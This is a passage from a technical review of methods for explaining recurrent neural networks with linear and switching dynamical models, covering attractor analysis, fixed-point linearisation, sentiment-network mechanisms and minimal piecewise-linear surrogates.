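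The first network was close to a line attractor, which can rest at any point along a line of states and stores the running total as its position on that line. Its memory came from a single slow mode. The second was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity excites the next and none sustains itself, so its memory came from the time a signal takes to travel down the chain. Extra connections from every stage to the last kept the chain's activity approximately low-dimensional.

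Their units operate in continuous time:

τż = −z + Bz + input.

An isolated unit's response to input decays with time constant τ, and a mode of B with a real eigenvalue λ below 1 has time constant τ/(1 − λ). In the workshop version of the study, each network had 500 units. The line attractor had one eigenvalue of 0.999 and 499 eigenvalues of 0.2, which correspond to time constants of 1,000τ and 1.25τ. All the chain's eigenvalues were zero, so all its time constants were τ.

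Qian and colleagues recorded 25 units (5%) from each network and fitted a latent LDS with five latent variables, giving the fitting procedure the true input. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had a single slow mode. Qian and colleagues then computed each model's "line attractor score", which is log₂ of the ratio of its longest time constant to its second-longest. Earlier work had treated a score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, a ratio of more than 64, although the chain's true score is 0.

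Therefore, neither the score nor the quality of the fit could distinguish the two mechanisms. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* likewise warns that accurate reconstruction of neural activity may not mean a model has captured the underlying dynamics.

The chain is hard to summarise for the same reason as the 50-step delay discussed earlier. A plain chain that receives its input at the first stage and is read at the last has a minimal order equal to its number of stages. A model with far fewer latent variables can imitate such a long memory only if it has eigenvalues close to 1. Recording more units would not solve this if the researcher still chose a small model. Qian and colleagues point out that the usual rule, which keeps just enough latent variables to explain a set share of the variance, would select at most two for these networks.

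### Why high-variance activity looks slow

To analyse the problem mathematically, Qian and colleagues replaced the input with independent noise of equal size in every unit. They then fitted a smaller network consisting of only the recorded units. With unlimited data and negligible regularisation, the fitted weights are

B_fit = (BS)ₒₒ(Sₒₒ)⁻¹,

where S is the long-run covariance of the full network and the subscript oo selects the recorded rows and columns. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the one-step regression for J. If every unit is recorded, it returns B exactly.

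The formula becomes very simple if one records activity along a single direction a, where a is a vector of length 1. Measure variance in units of an isolated unit's variance. The covariance then satisfies (I − B)S + S(I − B)ᵀ = 2I. Multiplying by aᵀ on the left and a on the right gives aᵀ(I − B)Sa = 1. The fitted weight b is aᵀBSa/aᵀSa, so 1 − b = 1/(aᵀSa), and the fitted time constant is

τ/(1 − b) = τ × (variance along a).

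The fit therefore makes any high-variance direction look slow, whatever the reason for its variance. Three examples show different ways the result can be wrong.

In a plain chain of D units, noise accumulates from unit to unit, and Qian and colleagues' formulas imply that the last unit has a variance of about 2√(D/π). For D = 500 this is 25, so a model fitted to the last unit alone has a time constant of 25τ. The unit's activity is slow, with an autocorrelation of about 0.30 at a lag of 25τ, compared with 0.37 in the fitted model. But the fitted model represents a unit that sustains its own activity, when the slowness comes from a long line of unrecorded units. Qian and colleagues proved that the same error occurs with any fixed number of recorded units at the end of a chain. As the chain grows, the largest fitted eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach 0.

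**A strong one-way connection.** Suppose one unit drives another with a weight of 10:

τż₁ = −z₁ + 10z₂ + ξ₁,  τż₂ = −z₂ + ξ₂,

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are noise. The variance of z₁ is 1 + 10²/2 = 51, so a model fitted to z₁ alone has a time constant of 51τ. This time even the timescale is wrong. At a lag of 5τ the true autocorrelation is 0.04, while the model gives 0.91. The fit uses only how z₁ changes from one instant to the next, and z₁ changes smoothly because most of its noise has already passed through z₂. Comparing autocorrelations at longer lags would expose the error immediately.

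When a network has a real line attractor and only some of its units are recorded, the fitted slow mode decays too fast. One example is a symmetric network of 500 units with the same eigenvalues as Qian and colleagues' line attractor and a slow mode spread evenly across the units. If 25 units are recorded, the slowest fitted time constant is 51τ instead of 1,000τ, because the faster modes act like observation noise on the slow one. The other fitted time constants are correct at 1.25τ, so the model still has one clearly separate slow mode.

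Qian and colleagues proved a more general version of this last result. If the weight matrix is normal (BBᵀ = BᵀB, which includes every symmetric matrix), the real parts of the fitted eigenvalues stay within the range of the true ones. Partial recording can then hide a slow mode or make it look faster, but it cannot create a mode slower than any in the network. The false slow modes arise in non-normal networks, where activity in one direction can strongly drive activity in another without being driven in return.

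Low-rank networks can have this property too. Qian and colleagues studied networks with B = MNᵀ in which every column of M is orthogonal to every column of N. All the eigenvalues of B are zero, but noise along N produces large activity along M. With strong connections and unlimited data, a rank-r network produces r fitted eigenvalues near 1. In shorter simulations with 5% of the units recorded, they found r − 1 such eigenvalues, which gave a false line attractor for rank 2 and a false plane of slow states for rank 3. In nonlinear low-rank networks, partial recording led to false fixed points and limit cycles.

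These results do not contradict the bound of 2r latent variables. Valente and colleagues' networks carry information forward only through the low-rank matrix J, whereas each unit in Qian and colleagues' networks also retains some of its own past activity. Over a short step of length ατ, their complete update matrix is (1 − α)I + αB, which generally has full rank even when B has rank 2.

### What changes when every unit can be read

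With an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit without observation noise and knows the input exactly. The next hidden state is a function F(h, u) of the current state h and input u, so h is Markov given u. A model that uses the complete state therefore needs no latent variables to make up for missing history. If the update is linear, regressing the next state on the current state and input recovers its matrices, as long as the recordings vary in every direction of the state and input space. Without injected noise, the recordings may miss many of these directions, but the researcher can start the network from new states or read the weights directly.

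The recording must include everything the network carries forward. An LSTM, for example, carries forward a cell state as well as its hidden output, so a recording of the hidden output alone is partial. In a network with several recurrent layers, a recording from one layer is also partial.

Linear models with noise terms remain useful for such networks. *Convergent neural dynamical systems for task control in artificial networks* describes fitting linear-Gaussian state-space models to the hidden units of trained recurrent networks, partly because this allows direct comparison with brain recordings. But if the network has no noise, the model's noise terms must account for the errors caused by nonlinearity and discarded dimensions. Those errors can be correlated over time, which violates the Kalman filter's assumption that they are independent across time steps.

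Researchers can also turn a complete recording back into a partial one by reducing it to a few principal components. Suppose the columns of U are the orthonormal directions they keep. In a linear network with update matrix J, the kept activity evolves independently of the rest only if

UᵀJ(I − UUᵀ) = 0,

which means that the discarded directions do not drive the kept ones. For a low-rank J = MNᵀ, it is enough to keep the columns of N. PCA may keep M instead, because the activity there can be much larger.

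Discarding a low-variance direction can go badly wrong, as it does for the pair of units with a one-way connection of weight 10. The first principal component accounts for 99% of the variance, and a one-variable model of that component has a time constant of 51τ. The original recording was complete, but the discarded direction, which has only 1% of the variance, drives the kept direction with a weight of 9.9.

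If the network's weights are known, the small model can also be checked against them. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* fits a small circuit to a network's activity and derives that the circuit's recurrent weights should equal QᵀWQ, where W holds the network's recurrent weights and Q maps the circuit's variables to the units. In the two-unit example, however, projecting the true weights onto the first principal component gives 0.98, exactly the weight in the misleading one-variable model. Agreement with the projected weights therefore does not rule out a false slow mode, and one also has to check how strongly the discarded directions drive the kept ones.

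Qian and colleagues recommend testing a proposed attractor by perturbing the activity directly, which is difficult in a brain but easy in an artificial network. In the two-unit example, suppose we set z₁ to 1 and z₂ to 0 and switch off the noise. The activity then falls to 37% of its starting value after a time τ, whereas the fitted model predicts 51τ.

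## Linearising the network around its fixed points

A researcher who has a network's weights can compute its local dynamics directly instead of inferring them from recordings. Near any hidden state h* and input u*, the update is approximately

F(h, u) ≈ F(h*, u*) + J(h − h*) + B(u − u*),

where the Jacobian J contains the derivatives of F with respect to the hidden state, and B contains its derivatives with respect to the input. If h* is a fixed point, so that F(h*, u*) = h*, the deviation x = h − h* follows x' = Jx + B(u − u*). This is the state update of a linear state-space model. At any other state a constant term F(h*, u*) − h* remains, and the state drifts even when x = 0.

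In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) turned linearisation around fixed points into a method for explaining trained networks. They proposed that one can often work out how a network performs its task from its fixed points and the linear dynamics around each.

### Finding fixed points and slow points

Running a network until it stops moving finds only stable fixed points. Running it backwards finds points that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. Sussillo and Barak therefore search for states where the network moves slowly, by minimising the speed function

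q(h) = ½|F(h, u*) − h|².

They worked in continuous time, with the velocity in place of F(h, u*) − h. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the discrete form used here. Since q is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else, an ordinary optimiser can find all types of fixed point. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on its task and select several hundred of the hidden states it visits.
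2. Starting from each one, adjust h to minimise q while holding the weights and the input constant.
3. Label the result a fixed point if q is zero to within numerical tolerance, and a slow point if q is small but larger than that.
4. Compute J at each point and find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

Many starting states are necessary because q usually has several minima, and the optimiser can stop at one where q is above zero. The gradient of q is (J − I)ᵀ(F(h, u*) − h), which can vanish while the network's state is still changing if J has an eigenvalue of 1. Some of the minima where q is above zero are "ghosts", which remain after two fixed points merge and disappear as a parameter changes. Trajectories still converge towards a ghost and slow down as they pass through it.

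On a short task, a slow point can work as well as a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to report the average of the last two input pulses, which requires storing two numbers. The network stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points. The state drifted along the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but a trial took only about 30 seconds. Around a slow point, the linear model is useful only at intermediate distances. The displacement x from the slow point must be large enough for Jx to outweigh the drift, but small enough for it to outweigh the curvature of F.

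The fixed points also depend on the constant input. In another network, a constant input set the frequency of a sine wave, and each of the 51 frequencies had its own fixed point, which existed only with the input for that frequency. The oscillations stayed far from these points, yet the unstable eigenvalues at each point closely matched the target frequency. But the local linear model cannot explain the wave's amplitude, because its oscillations grow without limit.

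### One unit with one or three fixed points

The single unit h' = tanh(wh) shows what a local model captures and misses. Its fixed points solve h = tanh(wh), and the Jacobian at each is the slope w(1 − h²).

At w = 0.9, the only fixed point is h = 0, with slope 0.9. The local model x' = 0.9x is accurate near this point. Starting from 0.1, the unit never falls more than about 1.5% below the model's prediction, but starting from 1, it reaches 0.35 after five steps, while the model predicts 0.59.

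At w = 1.5, the network has three fixed points. Those at ±0.859 are stable with slope 0.39, so a small deviation shrinks by about 60% per step. The origin is unstable with slope 1.5, so a small deviation grows by half per step. Simulation from any positive state ends at 0.859 and from any negative state at −0.859. Minimising q also finds the origin whenever the search starts between −0.439 and 0.439.

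None of the three local models describes the switch between the stable points. The model at 0.859 predicts a return to 0.859 from every starting state, including negative ones. The model at the origin correctly predicts which way the state leaves, but it also predicts that the state then grows without bound.

The problem is clearer when the unit receives an input u, so that h' = tanh(1.5h + u). If the unit is resting at −0.859, a single pulse above 1.288 moves it past the origin, and it then settles at 0.859. A pulse of 1.4 takes it to 0.112 on the first step. The local model at −0.859 has an input derivative of only 0.263, so it predicts that the same pulse takes the unit to −0.49, after which it returns to −0.859. A pulse of 1.2 is too small to cause a switch, but it leaves the unit near the origin. The unit then needs seven more steps to come within 0.1 of its resting value, compared with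 two in the local model.

### The flip-flop network

Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a network of 1,000 units that stored three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. The search started from 600 states and found 26 distinct fixed points.

Eight of the fixed points were stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. Trajectories that started just off a saddle along that direction ran to the stable points on either side. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

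To test whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak varied the size of a pulse that normally flipped one bit. As they increased the pulse from zero, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle before returning, until the pulse was large enough to flip the bit. The saddle therefore marks the threshold for flipping the bit, as the origin does for the single unit. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, which a designed memory network would not need.

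For ReLU networks the search is unnecessary. As long as every unit stays on its current side of zero, the update is exactly h' = Ah + b, so if I − A is invertible, the only candidate is h* = (I − A)⁻¹b. This is a fixed point of the network if it lies in the region where that formula applies. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, use this to put a lower bound on the size of a piecewise-linear model. P ReLU units create at most 2ᴾ regions, each with at most one isolated fixed point, so reproducing all 26 points of the flip-flop network would take at least five ReLU units. Tamura and Tanaka also point out that fixed points alone do not describe how a network moves between regions.

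### Left and right eigenvectors

Each eigenvalue λ of J has a right eigenvector r, with Jr = λr, and a left eigenvector ℓ, with ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ. If one scales them so that ℓᵀr = 1, the effect of an input u after k further steps is

JᵏBu = Σ λᵏ r(ℓᵀBu),

with one term for each mode. The left eigenvector determines how much of the input enters the mode, and the right eigenvector gives the direction in which the network holds it. These can be very different directions. Consider two units with

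J = [[0.9, 0.5], [0, 0.4]].

The slow mode has eigenvalue 0.9, right eigenvector (1, 0) and left eigenvector (1, 1). The network therefore holds the memory in the first unit, but the amount it stores is the sum of what the input adds to both units. An input that adds 1 to the second unit alone moves the state to (0.5, 0.4) after one step and (0.65, 0.16) after two steps. An input that adds 1 to the first unit and subtracts 1 from the second adds nothing to the slow mode, and its effect shrinks by 60% per step.

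Networks can use the left eigenvector to select inputs. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) studied networks that received two noisy streams and had to add up the one indicated by a context cue. In each context, one mode had an eigenvalue of 1 and the rest decayed quickly. That mode's left eigenvector, called the selection vector, overlapped strongly with the relevant stream and was almost orthogonal to the other. Changing the cue changed the fixed points and the selection vector, so each context had its own linear model.

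### Reducing a local model

If C contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden state, then J, B and C form a linear state-space model with as many state variables as the network has units. One can use realisation theory to reduce that number. The full model's Markov parameters are CB, CJB, CJ²B and so on, the same numbers one would measure by sending very small pulses to a network resting at h*. Pulse tests work only at stable fixed points, because the network moves away from unstable ones, but one can calculate the Markov parameters at a saddle too.

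Each mode contributes (Cr)(ℓᵀB)λᵏ to the response. If the eigenvalues are distinct, a mode belongs to the minimal realisation only if both Cr and ℓᵀB are nonzero. In the two-unit example, the fast mode has right eigenvector (1, −1), so it disappears if the output is h₁ + h₂. One state variable is then enough:

x' = 0.9x + (b₁ + b₂)u,  y = x,

where b₁ and b₂ are the entries of B. The fixed-point method by itself would report two modes.

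For a large network at a stable fixed point, balanced truncation can rank the directions and drop the weakest. The Gramians it relies on do not exist at a saddle, so one has to separate out the unstable modes, keep them, and reduce the rest. Balanced truncation can also overrate very slow stable modes when inputs are short. For equal input and output weights, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 steps has a Hankel singular value ten times that of a mode with a time constant of 100. Over a 175-word review, the ratio is only three, so Gramians restricted to that length give a fairer ranking.

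The truncation error bound limits how far the small local model can differ from the full local model, but not how far either can differ from the network.

### Line attractors in sentiment networks

The 2019 study of sentiment networks by Maheswaranathan and colleagues is the best-known application to language. They found about 500 approximate fixed points in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, with the input set to zero. The points lay along a curve roughly parallel to the readout weights. Without input, the state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. The curve was an approximate line attractor, so the state's position along it could store a running total of sentiment.

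Positive and negative words had opposite projections onto the left eigenvector of the slowest mode, while neutral words had projections near zero. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve, so each positive or negative word moved the state a little way towards one end. The slow mode, with its time constant of about 1,000 words, kept it there. In nearly all cases, the LSTM essentially counted positive and negative words. Three other architectures and two more datasets gave similar results, although one plain recurrent network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

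This explanation was clear, but it did not provide a working surrogate for the LSTM. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the linear model at the nearest fixed point to predict each next state from the true current state, with an error of about 10%. When they ran the linear dynamics forward for many steps, the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged. The linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM.

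A slow mode makes this accumulation worse because it also preserves errors. If every step adds the same small error to a mode with eigenvalue 0.5, the total never exceeds twice that error. With eigenvalue 0.999, the total reaches about 160 times that error after 175 steps.

A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, and Brenner and Koppe's linear AL-RNNs later did about as well as nonlinear ones on IMDb. The linearised network therefore failed because its derivatives were accurate only locally, not because sentiment classification requires nonlinear memory. Fitting a surrogate to the network's behaviour is likely to reproduce its outputs better than copying its Jacobian.

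Later studies confirmed and extended the mechanism. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that networks sorting text into three categories had a triangular sheet of slow points and two slow modes, while networks sorting text into four had three slow modes. N separate categories need N − 1 dimensions, because only the differences between the class scores matter. Networks predicting five-star ratings needed only two dimensions. Word counts from the training data predicted the number of dimensions, but stronger regularisation could reduce it, so it also depends on how the network was trained.

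*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* describes a broader finding that networks trained on the same task have different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. In one exception, Smith and colleagues trained a network on the three-bit task together with a switching linear model built from its Jacobians, and the network's fixed points differed from those of a network trained alone.

### Inputs that move the state off the line

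Counting words cannot explain how a network handles "not good". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied this in a GRU, another gated network, trained on Yelp reviews. They again found a line attractor, but words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed the state away from it for 5 to 10 steps. Until the state returned, the input matrix B was different, so the same word had a different effect.

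Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in these displacements, and their average time constants were 2.6 and 4.3 words. Neither direction appeared in the first two principal components of the hidden state. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found them by looking for words that changed B. Removing these directions from the state at every step disrupted the network's handling of context but not its counting of positive and negative words.

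A linear model at the line attractor misses this because its B is constant. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo corrected it by letting B depend linearly on the displacement:

B(h) ≈ B(h*) + Σ (mᵀ(h − h*))M,

where each term has its own direction m and matrix M. One, two and three such terms captured 83%, 96% and 98% of the variation in B across modifier words. The corrected update is no longer linear, because it multiplies the state by the input. They then added similar terms to a model that only counted words, along with weights for the start and end of a review. Its accuracy rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%.

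### Curved attractors and eigenvalues of 1

A linear model can have a line or a plane of fixed points, but not a curved set. This matters for a network that stores an angle, such as the direction an animal is facing, on a ring of fixed points. Suppose the ring has radius 1. The local model at one point treats the tangent there as the slow direction, so an input that moves the state 0.5 along the tangent leaves it 12% too far from the centre. The real network would pull the state back to the ring. A quarter of the way round, the model's slow direction points along the ring's radius, and in the real network displacements in that direction decay quickly.

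Perfect line and ring attractors also have an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along the attractor, so the linear model doesn't determine whether the network is stable there. The Hartman-Grobman theorem, which Smith and colleagues cite in support of the method, guarantees that the linear model behaves qualitatively like the network near a fixed point only if no eigenvalue has magnitude 1. For example, the updates h' = tanh(h) and h' = h + h³ both have slope 1 at the origin, so both have the local model x' = x, in which the state stays constant. But a state that starts at 1 decays slowly under the first update, to about 0.12 after 100 steps, and grows under the second.

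*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) shows that very small changes to a network can alter its fixed points in such cases. One example is a two-unit network with a line of fixed points, each with eigenvalues 0 and −2. The network runs in continuous time, so the neutral eigenvalue is 0 instead of 1. Almost any small change to the weights or biases replaces the line with either one stable point, or two stable points with an unstable one between them. Random changes to a six-neuron ring left between 2 and 12 fixed points.

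The slow movement remains even when most of the fixed points disappear. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem of Fenichel to show that, if the original attractor is bounded and attracts strongly enough from the sides, a small change leaves a nearby curve or surface of the same shape along which the state drifts slowly. They also prove a partial converse: if the fastest drift along such a surface is η, a change of size at most η to the dynamics would turn it into a perfect attractor. The speed along the surface is therefore a better guide than the number of fixed points to how well a network remembers. In the sentiment LSTM, it makes little difference whether the 500 points are true fixed points, because a review ends long before the drift becomes large.

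### Transient growth

Eigenvalues describe what happens to a disturbance in the long run, but it can grow first. This can happen when J is non-normal, as in the networks with strong one-way connections that produced false slow modes. *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (2026) notes that an analysis based only on eigenvalues cannot detect such growth. For example, both eigenvalues of

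J = [[0.5, 4], [0, 0.5]]

are 0.5, which suggests that disturbances halve at each step. But a disturbance of 0.1 in the second unit moves the first by 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 over the next four steps. In a nonlinear network, this could carry the state out of the region where the local model is accurate. The Markov parameters do reveal the growth: with input to the second unit and output from the first, they are 0, 4, 4, 3, 2 and so on after D.

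Trained networks can be strongly non-normal. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) analysed the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates 4,096 units for 50 steps while attending to different parts of an image. With the network's memory of earlier steps held constant, the largest eigenvalue at a fixed point had a median magnitude of 0.15. Yet the largest factor by which one step could stretch a disturbance had a median of 3.2 and a maximum of 74. Training had increased the ratio of this factor to the eigenvalue's magnitude from about 7 to about 23.

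One can also compute Jacobians at the states a network actually visits. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* for small recurrent models solving hard Sudoku puzzles. In their attention-based model, after 512 steps on solved puzzles, disturbances along the state's direction of travel shrank to about 0.3 of their size in one step, while those in the direction of greatest growth grew about 27-fold. The computation had settled, although single steps still amplified disturbances in some directions.

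### Computation away from fixed points

In Hannagan's classifier, the fixed point moves at every step because the network's memory changes. The state was on average 5.9 units from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one, so it lagged behind the fixed point as it moved. A single linear model would not capture this movement.

Other networks settle into a repeating cycle. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) uses Floquet analysis for these cases, which multiplies the Jacobians around one full cycle. The eigenvalues of the product show whether nearby trajectories return to the cycle.

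Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, found a network whose fixed point reveals very little about its computation. A hidden Markov model jumps at random between a few discrete states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. Torre and colleagues trained ReLU networks, driven by random noise at every step, to reproduce the statistics of these symbols. The network they found has a single fixed point, whereas the flip-flop network has a stable fixed point for each state.

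The networks always converged to a single fixed point without noise, but with noise their activity travelled around closed orbits, which grew with the noise level. In the simplest networks, the orbit had two slow regions, each where a different output symbol was more likely, with fast transitions between them. Networks that imitated more richly connected models combined several such orbits.

The update equation in the study has no bias terms, which would explain why linearisation at the fixed point fails. In a ReLU network without biases, h = 0 is always a fixed point, so it must be the single one that Torre and colleagues found. Every unit's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, so J does not exist there. Weaker noise would not help, because multiplying all the inputs by a positive number scales the whole trajectory by the same number without changing its shape.

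Torre and colleagues learned more from Jacobians computed along the orbits. In the slow regions, almost all directions were contracting. At the exit from each region, a few directions became unstable, and small differences in the noise determined whether the state left or stayed. In a network imitating a two-state model, two groups of three "kick neurons" controlled the exits, one group for each direction of travel. Silencing these neurons trapped the network's state in its current slow region, and doubling their activity made the state overshoot the other region.

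## Surrogates for networks that one linear model cannot match

Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network has 26 fixed points, each with its own local linear model, but none of these models describes how the network moves between fixed points, as a surrogate for the whole network must. Such a surrogate can switch between several linear models, keep a nonlinear update but apply it to only a few variables, or track nonlinear functions of the hidden state that evolve linearly.

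### Switching between linear models

A switching linear dynamical system (switching LDS) has several sets of matrices, and a discrete variable k, the mode, selects the set to use at each step:

x' = Aₖx + Bₖu + bₖ + noise.

In a basic switching linear dynamical system (LDS), the mode k switches at random with fixed probabilities. In a recurrent switching LDS, the probabilities also depend on the state x, so the position of the state can determine the mode.

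The single unit h' = tanh(1.5h + u) from the previous section shows what switching adds. Replace tanh with three straight lines: one with slope 1 through the origin, and the tangents at the two stable fixed points. Without input, this gives

x' = 1.5x for |x| ≤ 0.470,
x' = 0.394x + 0.520 for x > 0.470,
x' = 0.394x − 0.520 for x < −0.470.

This surrogate has the same three fixed points as the unit, with the same slopes. A single pulse moves it from −0.859 to 0.859 if the pulse is larger than 1.288, exactly as in the network. After a pulse of 1.4, the surrogate comes within 0.1 of its new resting value in seven steps, while the unit takes eight.

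Fitting such a model to recordings is harder, because the procedure must estimate the matrices, the boundaries and the hidden state together, and it can settle on a poor solution. Wu, Asamoah and colleagues (*Exploring the suitability of piecewise-linear dynamical system models for cognitive neural dynamics*, 2025) therefore fitted each model 40 times from different starting values and kept the best fit. They first simulated decisions between two options with a three-mode system, in which one mode accumulates evidence and each of the other two pulls the state towards one choice. On continuous recordings of this system, a recurrent switching LDS predicted each of the next ten steps better than a linear model. On simulated spike counts, which are noisier, only about 20% of the fits were good when neurons averaged 0.5 spikes per time bin.

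Wu and colleagues then compared the models on recordings of about 200 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. With 2 to 24 latent variables, a two-mode model had no clear advantage over a linear one in predicting the next time bin. But when they fitted separate linear models to two periods of the task, the dynamics were stable while the monkey was deciding and unstable around the eye movement that reported the decision. They started a two-mode model from these two solutions to give it the best chance of keeping them apart. Fitting still removed the difference and left almost the same dynamics as a single linear model.

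The activity may have been close to linear. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the dynamics changed with time while the state stayed in roughly the same place. Their model's mode depended only on the state's position, so it could not apply two different rules at the same position. A surrogate for a network with a context cue would have the same problem unless its mode also depended on the cue. The test was also limited, because a linear model can predict one 80-millisecond bin of noisy counts well and still have the wrong long-run behaviour.

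With an artificial network, the weights can supply the matrices. Smith and colleagues used the network's own Jacobians in their switching model:

e = E(x),  x' = e + J(e)(x − e) + B(e)(u − u*).

Here E is a small feedforward network that maps each state x to a fixed point e, and J(e) and B(e) are the derivatives of the original network's update at e. The method does not require choosing the number of modes, and e can vary continuously, for example along a line attractor.

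Smith and colleagues trained the network and its surrogate together. They penalised linearisation points that the network's update would move, and they penalised differences between the surrogate's state x and the network's hidden state. On the three-bit memory and context-dependent integration tasks, the surrogate could run for whole trials. It had a smaller error than ordinary linearisation, even though ordinary linearisation only had to predict one step at a time from the true state.

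When Smith and colleagues started from an already trained three-bit network, joint training moved its fixed points to a new arrangement of eight. The surrogate then described the new network accurately, but this does not help explain the original one. On the integration task, joint training left the arrangement of fixed points much the same.

The method can also show that switching is unnecessary. Smith and colleagues used it inside a larger model of recordings from a monkey reaching through a maze. The surrogate could have used different linear dynamics at each step, but its eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial.

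They expect the method to fail when linear models around fixed points describe the dynamics poorly. The noise-driven networks of Torre and colleagues would be one such case, because their only fixed point has no Jacobian.

### Exact linear regions in almost-linear networks

An AL-RNN switches between linear models without a separate mode variable. Its update is

x' = Ax + Wφ(x) + b,

where φ applies a ReLU to the last P entries of x and leaves the others unchanged. Within each of its regions, at most 2ᴾ in number, the update is exactly x' = (A + WD)x + b, where D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which ReLUs are on.

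The three-line surrogate above is an AL-RNN with P = 2:

x' = 1.5x − 1.106·ReLU(x − 0.470) + 1.106·ReLU(−x − 0.470).

Adding the two quantities inside the ReLUs as extra state variables puts the model in the standard form. The two ReLUs cannot both be on, so only three of the four on/off combinations occur, and the model has three regions.

If the data are noisy and the state is near a boundary, it can be unclear which region produced an observation. Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026), in *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, studied this with a version of the AL-RNN whose units switch on with a certain probability. They started from 12 models of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. The models had been trained by teacher forcing, which regularly overwrites part of the model's state with observed values. Herz and colleagues then adjusted all the parameters to make short stretches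 of data more probable under the models. The adjusted models assigned higher probability to new data, but their long-run behaviour was worse. Before the adjustment, nearby trajectories separated at almost the correct rate, but afterwards the models were far too stable. A better statistical fit can therefore make a surrogate less useful for studying its dynamics.

### The fewest regions for a set of fixed points

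Tamura and Tanaka's proof of the lower bound uses the earlier point that each region contains at most one isolated fixed point. If none of the points lies on a boundary, a surrogate needs at least Q regions to reproduce Q such points, so the number of ReLUs, P, must be at least log₂ Q, rounded up. The one-unit example has three fixed points, so its surrogate needs at least three regions and two ReLUs, which is what the three-line surrogate uses.

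A model of the minimum size may exist but be very hard to find by training. Tamura and Tanaka therefore train a larger one and simplify it:

1. Train an AL-RNN with 10 ReLUs, run it, and record which regions it visits and which of them contain a fixed point.
2. Replace one ReLU with the identity function. This removes the unit's boundary and merges regions that differ only in whether that unit is on.
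3. Reject the replacement if it merges two regions that each contain a fixed point. Otherwise, repeat step 2 with the remaining ReLUs.

The permitted sequences of replacements form a reduction tree, with the original model at its root and simpler candidates along its branches. A rejected branch needs no further search, because later replacements can only merge more regions. In the one-unit example, the tree has only a root, because replacing either ReLU would merge the middle region with one of the outer regions, and all three contain fixed points. With 10 ReLUs there are at most 1,024 sets of replacements, and the search took a median of 0.2 seconds.

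The tree shows which regions can merge, but not whether the merged model can reproduce the dynamics. Tamura and Tanaka therefore retrain each selected candidate, starting from the larger model's weights. They gradually change the chosen units from ReLU to identity and train the candidate to match the larger model's states and the on-off pattern of the remaining ReLUs.

They tested the method on simulated chaotic systems and on flip-flop memory tasks, with 30 random seeds for each. The trajectories of the Chua systems wind around several centres, and those of the Dadras system form four wings. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a working minimal model:

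| Target | Fixed points | Minimum ReLUs | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 3 | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 4 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras | 5 | 3 | 0% | 15% |
| 2-bit flip-flop | 9 | 4 | 48% | 92% |
| 3-bit flip-flop | 27 | 5 | 29% | 78% |

The 3-bit rates are for models with six ReLUs, one more than the minimum. For the chaotic systems, the rates for direct training come from the most successful small model size tested.

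Many failures on the chaotic systems occurred before retraining, because a large model with no suitable candidate in its tree counts as a failure. Only 16 of the 30 large models produced candidates for the 4-scroll system, and only 5 did for the 5-scroll system. When a large model had candidates, retraining succeeded about 92% of the time on the 4-scroll system and 48% on the 5-scroll system. Success therefore requires the initial training to find a solution that can be simplified.

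Successful models also did not always have their fixed points in the right places. The retrained models placed about 99% of them correctly for the 3-scroll system but only 22% for Dadras. The minimal memory models had all the stable fixed points that store the bits, but only 55% of the expected saddles with two bits and 41% with three. Models trained directly reproduced even fewer saddles. Since saddles mark the thresholds for changing a bit, a surrogate that misplaces them could respond incorrectly to weak pulses.

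These experiments simplified AL-RNNs that had been trained on data or a task. To explain a different kind of network this way, one would first have to train an AL-RNN to imitate it and check how closely the two match.

A "minimal" model here is one that visits the fewest regions, whereas a minimal realisation has the fewest state variables. Replacing a ReLU with the identity does not remove a state variable, and Tamura and Tanaka's models kept 20 throughout. Either count can be larger than the other, since a 50-step delay needs 50 state variables but only one region, while the one-unit example needs three regions but only one state variable. Minimal realisations of the same behaviour are identical up to a change of coordinates, but two models with the same minimal number of regions can behave differently.

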